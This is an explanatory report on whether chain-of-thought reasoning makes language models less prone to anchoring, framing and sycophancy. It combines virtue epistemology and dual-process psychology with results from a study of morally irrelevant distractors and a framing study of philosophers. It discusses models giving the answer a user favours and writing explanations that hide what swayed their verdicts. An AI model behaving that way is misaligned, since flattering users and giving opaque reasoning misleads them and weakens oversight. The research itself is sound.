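# Does chain-of-thought reasoning protect language models from framing, anchoring and sycophancy?

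## Intellectual virtue, situational bias and chain-of-thought reasoning

Chain-of-thought reasoning is the text that a language model writes between receiving a question and giving its final answer. It generally makes models better at mathematics, programming and other multi-step tasks. Whether it also makes them less likely to change an answer because of something irrelevant to which answer is right, as both models and people often do, is a separate question. A stray number in the prompt can pull an estimate towards it (anchoring). A choice can change when the same options are described as losses instead of gains (a framing effect). A model can also give the answer that a user or cited authority favours instead of the one it would otherwise give (sycophancy). All three are situational biases, and the feature that an experimenter adds to produce one, such as the number or the user's opinion,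 is called the cue.

Since the early 2010s, philosophers have debated whether reflection protects people from irrelevant influences. Many hold that a good thinker can reflect, notice such an influence and correct for it. Their critics, the epistemic situationists, cite experiments in which trivial features of a situation sway most people's thinking. Models that reason in writing are a convenient test case because an experimenter can ask a model the same question thousands of times, with and without an irrelevant cue, and with and without the reasoning.

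### Two conceptions of intellectual virtue

Virtue epistemology is a family of theories that explain knowledge and justified belief through the qualities of the thinker. Ernest Sosa introduced the idea of intellectual virtue into contemporary epistemology in his 1980 paper "The Raft and the Pyramid". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Epistemology* divides the philosophers who followed Sosa into two groups according to what they think an intellectual virtue is.

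Virtue reliabilists define an intellectual virtue as any stable quality that reliably leads a person to the truth. Their standard examples are faculties such as vision, memory and introspection. Sosa says a person has a virtue relative to an environment E if something in their inner nature would mostly lead them to reach the truth and avoid error about propositions in a field F, when they are in conditions C. For example, good eyesight is a virtue for judging the colours of nearby objects in daylight, even though it fails in the dark.

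Virtue responsibilists, including Linda Zagzebski and Lorraine Code, understand intellectual virtues as character traits that a person cultivates over time, such as open-mindedness, intellectual courage, carefulness and fair-mindedness. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that these traits make someone a better person in an intellectual sense, while good eyesight does not. The two conceptions overlap a good deal, since careful and open-minded people also tend to get more things right. Some critics cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Epistemology* see no reason to choose between the two.

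Many virtue epistemologists in both groups agree that, roughly, to know something is to believe the truth because of one's intellectual virtue. Sosa defines knowledge as apt belief and explains aptness with the example of an archer. A shot is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it shows skill, and apt if it hits the target because of that skill. If one gust blows a skilled archer's arrow off course and a second blows it back, the shot is accurate and adroit but not apt.

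The same condition deals with a type of case that had troubled earlier definitions of knowledge. In Zagzebski's example, a woman glances into her living room, sees a man in her husband's chair and concludes that her husband is in the room. The man is her husband's brother, but her husband is also in the room, dozing in another chair where she cannot see him. Her belief is true and she has good grounds for it, but she does not know that her husband is in the room, because she is right by luck rather than because of her good eyesight.

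This account makes knowledge depend on psychology. If most people's true beliefs come from something other than virtue, those beliefs are not knowledge.

### The situationist challenge

Situationism began in social psychology as the view that behaviour depends less on personal dispositions, and more on circumstances, than one might expect. *Epistemic Situationism* (Doris and Amaya, 2018), a review of an anthology with the same title, describes how philosophers applied the view first to ethics and then to epistemology. The ethical debate drew on studies of helping, two of which are summarised in *Situationism and intellectual character education* (de Borba, 2025). In one, passers-by who were not in a hurry were six times as likely to help someone in apparent distress as those in a hurry. In the other, people were five times as likely to help an apparently injured man who had dropped some books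 if no power lawnmower was running nearby.

Fewer studies bear on intellectual traits. Alice Isen and colleagues reported in 1987 that people who had just watched a few minutes of a comedy film, or received a small bag of candy, did better on two tests of creative thinking. In the candle task, subjects must fix a candle to a wall using only a box of tacks and some matches. In the Remote Associates Test, they must find a word that links three others. The other main source is Solomon Asch's work on conformity in the 1950s. Asch had subjects compare the lengths of lines after several confederates had given the same, plainly wrong answer. Many subjects went along with the majority at least some of the time.

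The philosopher Mark Alfano (2012), in *Expanding the situationist challenge to responsibilist virtue epistemology*, built an argument on such findings. It takes the form of three claims that cannot all be true:

1. Many people know quite a bit.
2. Knowledge is true belief that a person acquires and retains through the exercise of intellectual virtue.
3. Most people do not possess the intellectual virtues that responsibilists describe.

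If the second and third claims are true, most people know very little, which contradicts the first. Alfano treats the first as a platitude that should almost never be given up and uses the experiments to support the third, so he rejects the second, at least in its responsibilist form. The step from the experiments to the third claim depends on how general a virtue has to be. Responsibilists speak of courage or open-mindedness without qualification. On Alfano's reading, people have much narrower traits, such as open-mindedness while in a good mood, or the courage to disagree with a group that is not unanimous. Such traits may well be common, but Alfano thinks they are too uninspiring to be called virtues.

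Alfano (2014) directs a companion argument at reliabilists in *Expanding the situationist challenge to reliabilism about inference*. It replaces the third claim with the claim that people form most of their inferential beliefs through heuristics, or mental shortcuts. One example is availability, or judging how common something is by how easily instances come to mind. If such shortcuts are too unreliable to be virtues, then beliefs that rest on them are not knowledge, even when they are true. This argument does not challenge beliefs formed through ordinary perception.

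Olin and Doris (2014), in *Vicious minds*, broadened the challenge by arguing that human thinking varies enormously with slight changes of context, and that virtue epistemologists therefore face a trade-off. They can either define virtue modestly enough to fit what people are like, and lose its appeal as something to admire and aim at, or keep the ideal and accept that few people meet it. Axtell (2017), in *Thinking Twice about Virtue and Vice*, replies that the two demands apply to different things. Explaining how someone came to hold a particular true belief requires only a narrow, reliable ability, which need not be admirable. Praise for someone's conduct as an inquirer uses broader terms, which need not name a causal mechanism.

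Axtell also disputes the reading of the evidence. About a quarter of Asch's subjects never gave in to the majority, and Asch stressed that individuals were consistent, with those who resisted early on continuing to resist. A 1996 meta-analysis of 133 such studies in 17 countries found that conformity in the United States had declined since the 1950s, and that culture influenced the results more than the size of the majority did. These findings count against the view that people are uniformly pliable. But the responsibilist needs people to be consistent across different kinds of situation, not just over repeated trials of one task.

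Large replication projects in psychology did the most damage to the situationists' case. They reproduced fewer than half of the effects they tested, and the effects that did reappear were much smaller. In *Epistemic Situationism* (2017), Alfano reviewed the evidence by type. The findings on heuristics seemed robust, as did the effects of social pressure, though the latter were weaker than first reported. Effects of mood were harder to replicate, which casts doubt on the candy and comedy film studies. Findings on embodied cognition, such as the supposed influence of bodily sensations on judgment, almost always failed to replicate. Alfano concluded that the challenge to reliabilism about inference still stood, but that it would be prudent to suspend judgment on both responsibilism and the challenge to it.

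The human evidence that held up best is also the closest to the biases this report covers. Sycophancy resembles conformity to a group, and anchoring and framing come from the same research programme as the work on heuristics.

Virtue epistemologists have answered the challenge in several ways, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy and Doris and Amaya survey:

- Abrol Fairweather and Carlos Montemayor argue that heuristics are often more reliable than the traditional patterns of inference that people tend to misuse.
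- Samuelson and Church (2015), in *When cognition turns vicious*, defend the view that effortful thinking can monitor heuristics and interrupt them when they mislead.
- Nathan King points out that on Zagzebski's definition a person can perform an act of intellectual virtue, and so gain knowledge, without having the virtue.
- Robert Roberts and Ryan West recommend that people work on overcoming their natural intellectual defects.
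- Duncan Pritchard allows a friendly environment to supply part of what knowledge requires.
- John Turri denies that knowledge requires reliability at all, and asks only for an ability that does better than chance.
- Sosa compares intellectual competence to driving, which bad weather and heavy traffic can upset without showing that competent drivers are an illusion.

Several of these replies face objections. Alfano responds to King by asking where all the virtuous acts come from if most people lack the virtues. He responds to Turri and Pritchard by imagining a student who has no idea of the answer to a multiple-choice question. She has the teacher strike out two of the four options, picks one of the remaining two and happens to be right. She used some ability and beat the original odds, so on the weaker accounts she seems to know the answer, which is hard to believe. Doris and Amaya accept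 Sosa's point about driving but doubt that it saves the theory. If a person's competence works only in circumstances that she did not choose and does not know she depends on, her success again looks like luck.

### How chain-of-thought works

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. A sampling procedure then picks one token, which is added to the text, and the process repeats.

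When a model answers at once, it has to work out the answer in the computation behind its first few tokens. A chain-of-thought lets it do more computation before it answers and write down intermediate results, which become part of the input for everything that follows. Mistakes carry forward in the same way. The model can write that an earlier step was wrong, but that step and the cue normally both stay in the input.

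A formula helps to show where a cue can act. Let *x* be the prompt, including any cue, *z* a chain-of-thought and *y* a final answer. Then

P(*y* | *x*) = Σ P(*z* | *x*) · P(*y* | *x*, *z*),

where the sum runs over all the chains the model might write. The cue is part of *x*, and *x* appears in both factors. It can therefore change which reasoning the model writes, and it can also push the answer directly once the reasoning is on the page. In the second case the chain may contain no trace of the influence.

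Users can prompt a model to reason in writing, or developers can train it to. In prompted chain-of-thought, the user adds an instruction such as "think step by step" or a few worked examples, and the model usually writes a short series of steps. Reasoning models, which include most of today's leading systems, learn in training to write a long chain. Typically, the model attempts many problems with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics or programming, and the training makes chains that end in a correct answer more likely. These models often check their work, abandon an approach and try another. Many developers let users set how much a model reasons, and show them only a summary of the chain.

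A finding about an older model prompted to "think step by step" may not carry over to a model trained extensively in reasoning. That training rewards the final answer, and usually gives no separate reward for a chain of thought that accurately reports what produced the answer. A model that is good at checking algebra may still fail to discount a user's opinion. It is also disputed whether a chain of thought counts as reflection in the strict sense of examining one's own beliefs and the grounds for them.

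### Stability and accuracy

A model is stable with respect to a cue if it gives the same answer with and without the cue. It is accurate if its answer is right. Suppose a user asks a model for the capital of Australia, and it answers Sydney. If the user then says it must be Melbourne and the model still answers Sydney, the model is stable but inaccurate. Another model correctly answers Canberra but switches to Melbourne when the user suggests it, so it is accurate without the cue but unstable.

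Low stability limits accuracy. When a question has a single right answer and a cue changes the model's reply, at least one of the two replies is wrong. A model that changes its answer on 30 questions out of 100 therefore cannot average better than 85 per cent correct across the two conditions. High stability, however, does not guarantee high accuracy. A reliabilist virtue would need both, since a faculty that is consistently wrong is not a virtue. Some questions, such as moral dilemmas and choices between gambles, have no agreed right answer, and for these stability may be all an experimenter can measure.

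To measure situational bias, researchers have to compare how often a model gives each answer with and without the cue over many runs, or read the probabilities directly, because models sample their tokens and can answer the same prompt differently even when no cue is present. An average can also hide the effect if the cue shifts some answers one way and some the other. The cue also has to be irrelevant to the question. A number from a spinning wheel plainly is, but a user's opinion may carry a little evidence, so a model that gives it a little weight is not necessarily making a mistake.

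### Morally irrelevant distractors

In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026), Shaw, Hahn and colleagues applied the debate over character and situation directly to language models. They assembled 60 "moral distractors" (30 short texts and 30 images), divided equally into pleasant, neutral and unpleasant ones. In one pleasant text, the reader makes breakfast on a Saturday morning and settles down with the newspaper. In an unpleasant one, a foul-smelling drunk grabs the reader's sleeve outside a train station. The researchers removed extreme events, such as a death in the family, because these might really excuse someone from a duty.

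For the main test, the researchers placed each text before a moral scenario, joined by the word "Later", and had the model choose between two actions by answering A or B immediately, with no reasoning. For scenarios in which one action follows a common moral rule and the other breaks it, they computed the probability of the rule-following action as a share of the two actions' combined probability. The results below are for clear-cut scenarios, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run. The last two rows come from a smaller test with 50 scenarios.

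| Model | No text | Pleasant | Neutral | Unpleasant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 97.55% | 98.07% | 97.91% | 95.81% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.20% | 74.69% | 75.71% | 66.51% |
| Qwen3-4B | 97.98% | 99.05% | 98.79% | 86.09% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.82% | 99.71% | 99.64% | 98.75% |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning off | 95.46% | 99.30% | 99.37% | 88.04% |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning on | 99.37% | 99.37% | 99.36% | 98.18% |

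Unpleasant texts lowered the figure for every model, but by very different amounts. The headline result, a drop of about 30 points, came from Llama-3.2-3B, a small model. Neutral texts produced more than two thirds of that drop, so much of it seems to come from putting any story before the question. The figure for GPT-4.1, the only large model in the study, fell by about one point. The images had similar but weaker effects. An instruction to ignore morally irrelevant context helped Qwen3-4B considerably but did not help Llama-3.2-3B.

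The distractors also affected how models judged other people. With an unpleasant text in the prompt, Qwen3-4B's average probability of calling an everyday action wrong rose from about 12 to 33 per cent. In another test, the models judged conflicts that people had posted to an online forum, giving a verdict first and then a short explanation. The distractors shifted many of the verdicts but hardly changed the moral values the models appealed to in their explanations, so a reader would have had little sign that anything irrelevant had influenced the verdicts.

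Reasoning helped the one model on which Shaw and colleagues tested it. An unpleasant text lowered Qwen3-4B's score by about 7 points with reasoning off and by about 1 point with it on. This is weak evidence, because the test used only fifty scenarios and one small model, and scores were so close to 100 per cent that there was little room for differences to show. The researchers also read some of the chains and found that the model was still connecting the story to the choice. After a text about a messy roommate, for example, it wrote that "maybe the user is in a bad mood", and considered what a person in that mood would be likely to do.

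## The view that reflection steadies judgment

Qwen3-4B's drop is smaller with reasoning switched on, as one would expect if thinking before answering lets a thinker notice an irrelevant influence and discount it. Sosa gives an especially detailed account, among virtue epistemologists, of what reflection adds to ordinary competence. Psychologists who distinguish fast from slow thinking describe a mechanism by which reflection might correct a bias.

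### Animal and reflective knowledge

Sosa distinguishes two main grades of knowledge, animal and reflective. Animal knowledge is apt belief, meaning belief that is true because of the thinker's competence. A person who sees a cup on the table and believes it is there has animal knowledge, even if she has never thought about her eyesight. Grimm (2014) explains in *The Value of Reflection* that for reflective knowledge, her belief must also be guided by a well-founded view that her eyesight is reliable in these circumstances.

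Carter and McKenna trace three versions of Sosa's account of reflective knowledge in *Sosa versus Kornblith on Grades of Knowledge*. In 1991, Sosa required the person to understand how her belief came about and how it fits with her other beliefs. By 2007, he required a second competence, or meta-competence, in judging whether conditions suit the competence that produced the belief. Since 2010, he has held that the best kind of reflective knowledge, "knowing full well", requires the meta-competence to guide the belief. Roughly, the person must treat a reason to distrust a source as a reason to doubt the beliefs that come from it. Someone who knows that she misjudges distances in fog, but trusts her estimates in fog anyway, fails this condition.

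Sosa also divides a competence into three parts, which he calls seat, shape and situation. For a driver, the seat is her underlying skill, which she keeps even when asleep or drunk. Her shape is good if she is awake and sober, and her situation is good if the road and the light are. A bad mood affects a thinker's shape, while a misleading number or a unanimous group is part of her situation. Sosa relies on this division when he replies to the situationists with a comparison to driving. Doris and Amaya quote him as calling for "correction, not rejection" of virtue theory, on the grounds that people's competence just works in a narrower range of conditions than anyone had thought.

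Sosa ranks reflective knowledge above animal knowledge partly because it is more reliable, since a person who knows when a source is untrustworthy can stop relying on it. Perrine, who defends Sosa in *Against Kornblith Against Reflective Knowledge*, gives the example of someone who thinks back over what an acquaintance has told her, realises that much of it was false, and becomes more sceptical. A reader of two newspapers may also work out which is more accurate and follow that one when they disagree. Neither person needs to understand how her own mind works. Perrine grants that introspection is a poor way to find out whether something like anchoring produced a belief, but argues that people can notice a problem without knowing its cause, as a driver who is no mechanic can hear that her car sounds wrong and take it to a garage.

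These examples involve sources with a track record. A stray number that appears once in a question has no track record, so it is harder to see how this kind of reflection would expose it. The philosopher Hilary Kornblith goes further and denies that reflection makes beliefs more reliable.

Sosa also thinks that reflective knowledge is more admirable. Brogaard, in *Virtue Epistemology and Epistemic Responsibility*, suggests that the higher grades of knowledge are better because less of the thinker's success is due to luck, so she deserves more credit for it. Sosa borrows an image from the ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus, in which people search for gold in a dark room full of treasures. One of them may be holding the gold but cannot tell that it is gold. Gold found this way is still worth having, but Sosa thinks it is better to find it in the light.

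Another argument for reflection appeals to coherence. If a person asks herself whether she knows something and has to answer "maybe not", her belief conflicts with her own opinion of it. Grimm objects that this applies only to people who ask the question, and that people can often settle doubts without thinking about their own faculties. A woman who believes that her bank opens on Saturdays, and then hears that local banks are cutting their weekend hours, can phone the bank. Grimm concludes that reflection is valuable mainly because it gives people a kind of autonomy over their beliefs, which is closer to a moral benefit than an epistemic one. The bank example also shows that a thinker can correct an error by getting better evidence, without noticing what misled her.

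### Assessing the risk of error

In later work, Sosa adds that a good thinker assesses the risk of error before she commits to a judgment. He explained the idea to Richard Marshall in the interview *the virtue epistemologist* by comparing two kinds of archer. A competitor has to shoot when her turn comes, but Diana, who is hunting, can choose her shots. If she shoots at a distant animal in poor light and a strong wind, she may hit it through skill, but the shot was still badly chosen.

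Sosa treats judgment as a similar kind of attempt. A person who judges is trying to get the answer right through her competence, whereas a quiz contestant who guesses is only trying to say something true. The person judging therefore also has to consider whether her competence is enough to answer the question. If the risk of failure is too high, she should suspend judgment. In Brogaard's example, a person looking at an object at dusk can know full well that it is a car, but she should not judge that it is black, because dark blue cars look black in that light.

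An invented example shows how this could raise reliability. Suppose a person answers 80 questions in good conditions, where she is right 95 per cent of the time, and 20 in bad conditions, where she is right half the time. She gets 86 of the 100 right. If she recognises the bad conditions and suspends judgment in them, she is right on 95 per cent of the questions she answers. She also answers fewer questions, which Sosa counts as a drawback, since an archer who shot only from a foot away would be very reliable but not very impressive.

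For Sosa, the risk is too high when a belief is not safe enough to store in memory for later use and to pass on to other people, whatever they want it for. Navarro (2016), in *Acting in Order to Know, Knowing in Order to Act*, doubts that anyone can set such a standard without considering practical interests. On either view, the thinker needs some sign that the risk has gone up.

In one of Sosa's own examples, a man has no such sign. He sees a red wall and correctly believes that it is red, but a joker controls both the wall's colour and the lighting, and could just as easily have shown him a white wall in red light. Sosa says that the man has animal knowledge but not reflective knowledge, because he could not have told the difference. Someone who cannot tell when a cue is distorting her judgment seems to be in a similar position. Doris and Amaya object that success looks like luck if a person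 does not know which circumstances it depends on. Sosa has a good answer to this for people who can recognise bad conditions, but the situationists' examples mostly involve influences that people do not recognise.

Many experiments also require an answer to every question, so the thinker can't suspend judgment. She has to correct for the bias instead, and for that she needs some idea of its direction and size.

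### Fast and slow thinking

Dual-process theories in psychology try to explain how such correction works. As Samuelson and Church describe them, these theories divide thinking into two types. Type 1 processes are automatic and usually fast, and they use little working memory. Type 2 processes are slower and take more effort, and they let a person consider possibilities that she does not believe. Psychologists call this ability to separate a supposition from a belief "decoupling".

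In Samuelson and Church's version, Type 1 processes supply a default response, and Type 2 processes monitor it and step in when needed. For example, Epley and Gilovich found that people estimating when George Washington was elected president started from 1776, the year of the Declaration of Independence, and adjusted from there. A person who stopped adjusting too soon would give too early a date. With more effort, she might treat her first estimate as only one possibility, remember that the Constitution was not written until 1787, and choose a later year.

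The psychologist Keith Stanovich further divides Type 2 thinking into an algorithmic mode and a reflective mode. The algorithmic mode suppresses the automatic response and compares it with alternatives, and how well people do this is closely related to their intelligence. The reflective mode depends on a person's goals and values, such as whether she tends to gather enough evidence before reaching a conclusion. Stanovich's "reflective" is broader than reflection in the strict sense, since a person can gather evidence carefully without examining her own beliefs.

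Slow thinking can fail in several ways. A person may never question her first response, or may question it and let it stand. She may consider only one alternative when she needed several. She may also lack the necessary knowledge, such as the rules of probability, in which case trying harder will not help.

### Intellectual humility and self-vigilance

Samuelson and Church think fast thinking is often accurate, and see a vice only when slow thinking fails to correct a quick response that is wrong. They call the corresponding virtue intellectual humility, and define it as holding a belief as firmly as it deserves. Holding a belief too firmly is intellectual arrogance, and giving it up too easily is intellectual diffidence. A sycophantic answer resembles diffidence, although people usually associate giving way to others with humility.

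Their review identifies four habits that tend to reduce bias: using explicit rules of analysis, aiming for accuracy, expecting to defend one's judgments, and considering other points of view. Some of the evidence concerns differences between people. In a 1997 study, Stanovich and Richard West asked 349 students for their opinions on social and political issues and later had them rate the quality of arguments about the same issues. Students whose ratings depended more on argument quality and less on their prior opinions scored higher on a measure of open-minded thinking, even after the researchers controlled for cognitive ability. This correlation does not show that effortful thinking reduced the bias.

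Samuelson and Church think the agreement they find between philosophy and psychology could help remove the situationists' worry, though they say in a note that they are not trying to answer the situationists. Roberts and West address natural human failings more directly, treating intellectual virtues as correctives to them. This idea goes back to Philippa Foot's work on moral virtue. *Open mindedness as a corrective virtue* explains that Foot thought courage is a virtue only because people are inclined to run away or give in when they should stand firm.

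On this approach, evidence that people are prone to bias is a reason to cultivate intellectual virtues. Roberts and West recommend self-vigilance and intellectual vitality. A self-vigilant person knows that she is prone to certain errors, watches for signs of them and acts to correct them. An intellectually vital person is alert and inquisitive, which counters the tendency to mental laziness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes their proposal as conciliatory, with more weight on avoiding vice than on achieving virtue. It contrasts this with Alfano and Gus Skorburg's approach, which is to improve the information around people instead of relying on them to monitor themselves.

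### The argument from effortful correction

These ideas can be combined into an argument:

1. Situational biases arise when a thinker relies on a quick response that an irrelevant feature has distorted.
2. Effortful thought can detect the distortion and override the response.
3. Some thinkers are disposed to do this whenever an irrelevant feature would otherwise sway them.
4. Therefore, these thinkers' judgments remain stable when irrelevant features of the situation change.

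The first premise is not true of every bias. Samuelson and Church accept Stanovich's view that slow thinking itself produces some framing effects, when a person takes the given wording as her only model of the problem and reasons carefully from it.

Situationists would challenge the third premise. Samuelson and Church admit that humility may be hard to defend as a stable trait if it takes constant effort. Circumstances also affect humility. People tend to reason more carefully when they expect to defend their judgments, but under time pressure the same expectation leads them to give too much weight to whatever they heard first. If the situation determines when people reflect, the situationist challenge applies to reflection too. Samuelson and Church hope that practice can make good habits of thought automatic, but they present this as a question for further research.

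The argument depends mostly on its second premise, because a disposition to think hard offers no protection if hard thinking cannot find the bias. There is good evidence that people can override a response once something prompts them to reconsider it. For instance, asking people to consider that a competing hypothesis might be true reduces one-sided thinking. But in these experiments the researcher supplies the prompt. Stanovich and West found in 2007 that people favoured their own side of an issue regardless of their intelligence, but that more intelligent and open-minded people did better when explicitly told to consider other views. This is stronger evidence that people can correct a bias than that they can detect one unaided.

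The premise that reflection steadies judgment would be false for a particular cue if thinkers reasoned for longer, did better on ordinary questions as a result, and were still just as strongly affected by the cue. The improvement on ordinary questions would show that the extra reasoning had an effect. Without that improvement, a defender of the premise could always say that the thinkers had not tried hard enough.

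### The prediction for language models

Researchers often compare a language model's immediate answer to Type 1 thinking and its chain-of-thought to Type 2. The comparison is loose, since the same network produces both, but it leads to the testable prediction that a cue should have less effect when a model reasons first than when it answers immediately, and even less as the reasoning gets longer.

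To see why, let *b* be the size of the bias in immediate answers, measured as the rise in the percentage of answers that the cue favours. Let *d*(*L*) be the probability that reasoning of length *L* detects the bias and removes it completely. If this probability is the same for every question, and reasoning creates no new bias, the remaining bias is

*B*(*L*) = (1 − *d*(*L*)) · *b*.

If a cue shifts immediate answers by 20 percentage points and reasoning corrects the bias 60 per cent of the time, a shift of 8 points remains. Longer reasoning gives the model more chances to detect the problem, so *d*(*L*) should rise and the bias should fall.

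The prediction about length is less secure, because extra reasoning can also introduce bias. Samuelson and Church cite an experiment on hindsight bias, the tendency to see a known outcome as more predictable than it was. People who had to think of twelve reasons why a war might have ended differently showed more of this bias than those who had to think of two, probably because the struggle to find twelve reasons made the other outcomes seem less plausible.

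A fair test also has to control the length of the reasoning. Models tend to write more when a question is hard, and a cue may have more effect on hard questions. Comparing long chains with short ones could therefore make reasoning look harmful even if it helped on every question. A better test gives a model the same questions with different reasoning limits and measures the effect of the cue at each limit.

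## The view that reflection mostly confirms what is already believed

The argument from effortful correction fails if people who examine their beliefs usually end up approving them. Hilary Kornblith thinks they often do. In *On Reflection* (2012) and the essays in *Second Thoughts* (2019), he argues that philosophers have overvalued reflection because they misunderstand how it works. A person who assesses a belief forms a second belief about it (a second-order belief), such as that she has good reasons to expect rain. The same fallible mind produces both, so Kornblith sees no general reason to trust the second more than the first.

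### The regress argument

Kornblith criticizes, among others, the philosopher Laurence BonJour, who holds that a belief is justified only if it is based on critical reflection. BonJour imagines Norman, a reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence that clairvoyance is possible or that he has it. Norman comes to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York. BonJour says this belief is unjustified because Norman neglected his duty to reflect on it.

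Kornblith replies that nobody could satisfy such a requirement. Suppose a woman believes that it will rain, reflects, and concludes that she has good reasons for thinking so. Her conclusion is another belief, and it can help to justify the first only if it is justified itself. For that, she must have reflected on it too and reached a third belief, which she must also have reflected on, and so on without end.

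Chudnoff (2015), in the review *On Reflection, by Hilary Kornblith*, finds this convincing but thinks it defeats only some reflection requirements. The review distinguishes three:

- Reflective scrutiny requires a person to go through the process of checking her belief.
- Reflective endorsement requires her to believe, for good reasons, that she has good reason for it.
- Reflective standing requires only that good reasons for this second-order belief are available to her, whether or not she ever forms it.

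The regress refutes the requirement of scrutiny, and Chudnoff allows that it may also refute the requirement of endorsement, but it does not affect reflective standing. If a woman believes there is a hand in front of her because she sees it, that fact may itself be a good reason to think her belief is well founded, even if she never considers the question.

Smithies (2016), in *Reflection On*, defends the related view that a justified belief is one that would survive reflection by an idealised version of the person, who has the same evidence but reasons perfectly. On this account, children and animals can have justified beliefs, but Norman's belief is still unjustified. Nobody has to carry out the reflection, so there is no regress. Kornblith denies this connection between justification and reflection in a later reply to Smithies, *Epistemic Justification and Reflection*.

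Sosa also avoids the regress, since animal knowledge requires no reflection. Stephens and Tjøstheim (2020) explain in *The Cognitive Philosophy of Reflection* that Kornblith accepts this but sees no reason to treat reflective knowledge as a separate and better kind. In his view, one could just as well distinguish knowledge acquired on weekdays from knowledge acquired at weekends. Perrine answers that Sosa regards knowledge as an exercise of skill, and that assessing one's beliefs is a different skill from forming them. Kornblith, however, holds that reflective knowledge is better only if reflection makes beliefs more reliable, which is a question for psychology.

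### Invented reasons

Kornblith relies heavily on a study that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson published in 1977. They asked shoppers which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best, although all four were identical. The shoppers were more than three times as likely to choose the pair on the far right as the pair on the far left. They explained their choices by praising the knit or the texture. Apparently none of them mentioned position, and almost all denied its influence when asked.

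Psychologists call it confabulation when a person sincerely gives reasons that had little to do with her choice. *On the Epistemic Value of Reflection* (Ambardekar, 2024) describes similar findings. In a 1931 experiment, people who solved a problem with the help of a hint said the answer had just dawned on them, or credited their earlier studies. In later bystander studies, people denied that the presence of others had made them less likely to help, even when the researchers challenged them.

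Kornblith's explanation is that people who introspect assume they are rational, then work out what reasons a rational person would have had. This method does worst when the original choice was irrational, so he concludes that self-examination does the most harm to those who most need to improve.

He extends the point to deliberate reasoning. A doctor with a difficult case may lay out all the evidence and work consciously towards a diagnosis. Her reasoning will seem transparent to her, but unconscious biases can still affect how much weight she gives each piece of evidence, and unconscious processes can limit which diagnoses occur to her.

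Kornblith says that some reflective processes "sometimes act as sub-personal cognitive yes-men" (quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews), raising a person's confidence without making her more reliable. For example, a man might get 70 out of 100 questions right and be, on average, 70 per cent sure of his answers. If he reflects, keeps every answer and becomes 90 per cent sure, he is no more reliable than before and is now overconfident.

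The stockings study is weaker evidence than Kornblith suggests. His reviewer points out that people do not always prefer the rightmost of several identical items. Nisbett and Wilson themselves later suggested that order mattered more than position, because shoppers examined the right-hand pair last and remembered it best. If so, a shopper who praised its texture may have honestly reported how it seemed to her. The reviewer also asks what Kornblith means by saying that reflection "frequently" fails, and complains that he neglects research on when it helps. One proposal is that people tend to reflect when a thought feels difficult, and that this feeling is a useful sign that their first response is unreliable. But an irrelevant number or a change of wording may not produce that feeling.

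Smithies instead replies that careful reflection could have shown the shoppers that they had no reason to think the right-hand pair was better, even though it could not have shown them that position had influenced them. He also cites studies in which reflection helped. People did better at the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that involves moving discs between pegs, when they had to give a reason for each move. In another study, telling people to deliberate counteracted the identifiable victim effect, the tendency to give more to a particular person in need than to people described only by statistics.

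Smithies and Perrine both deny that reliability is the only thing that matters. Perrine thinks reflection can make a person's beliefs more coherent and improve her understanding, even if each belief already came from a reliable source. Smithies values the capacity to reflect because it makes people responsible for what they believe, but accepts that real people sometimes do better not to reflect. Both could be right even if reflection did nothing to reduce the influence of an irrelevant cue.

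### Looking at the evidence again

Ambardekar finds two separate arguments in Kornblith's work. The first is that reflection is reliable only if people can identify why they hold their beliefs, and they often cannot. The second is that reflection rarely changes beliefs for the better.

Ambardekar rejects the first argument with a story about two detectives. One suspects a butler of murder because of racial prejudice. He asks himself whether he has good reasons, invents some and keeps his belief. The other has no more insight into why he suspects the butler, but he goes through the evidence again instead of examining his own mind. He discovers that the butler's employer planted some of it, and changes his mind.

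As in Grimm's bank example, a thinker can correct an error without finding its source, but only if the second look at the evidence is less biased than the first. A prejudiced detective may misread the evidence twice, and someone choosing between options described as losses sees the same description each time she rereads the question.

Ambardekar treats this problem as part of the second argument. For the sake of discussion, he grants Kornblith's reading of the evidence on people who reflect alone. On this reading, they remember evidence for their beliefs better than evidence against them, and they are quicker to reject opposing evidence. As a result, they usually keep their original beliefs or become more attached to them.

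### A test on professional philosophers

*Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) describes the human experiment closest to this report's question. Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave people time to look at a problem afresh and instructions to do so. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them PhDs, and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects.

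The researchers randomly assigned half of the participants to a reflection condition. They asked this group to consider arguments for and against their first reaction, and to think about how they might respond to "different ways of describing the case". After reading each scenario, they had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering, and could take as long as they liked. The other half received no instructions about how carefully to think.

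Some of the scenarios followed the "Asian disease" problem, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman devised to demonstrate framing effects. In one version, a disease is expected to kill 800 people. Programme A will save 200 of them. Programme B has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and otherwise saves nobody. Another version describes the same programmes by how many people will die. A similar pair of scenarios concerned a nuclear accident.

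The table gives the percentage of participants who chose the gamble, Programme B, in the first such scenario they saw. The odds ratio compares the odds of choosing it under the two wordings.

| Group | "Die" wording | "Saved" wording | Difference | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophers | 79% | 32% | 47 points | 7.9 |
| Non-philosophers | 83% | 43% | 40 points | 6.4 |

The difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance, so the data do not show that philosophers were more susceptible, let alone less. Reflection did not detectably reduce the framing effect either, although it raised the median response time for the first scenario from 45 to 77 seconds. By the researchers' power calculation, the study would very probably have detected a fall in the overall odds ratio from about 7 to about 3, but it could have missed a smaller improvement.

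Participants also judged versions of the trolley problem. In one, a person diverts a runaway boxcar away from five people and onto a track where it will kill one. In another, the person saves the five by pushing a hiker in front of the boxcar. Participants rated each action from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). When the diversion came first, 24 per cent gave the two actions the same rating, compared with 45 per cent when it came second. The order effect was similar for a version in which the person drops the victim through a trapdoor.

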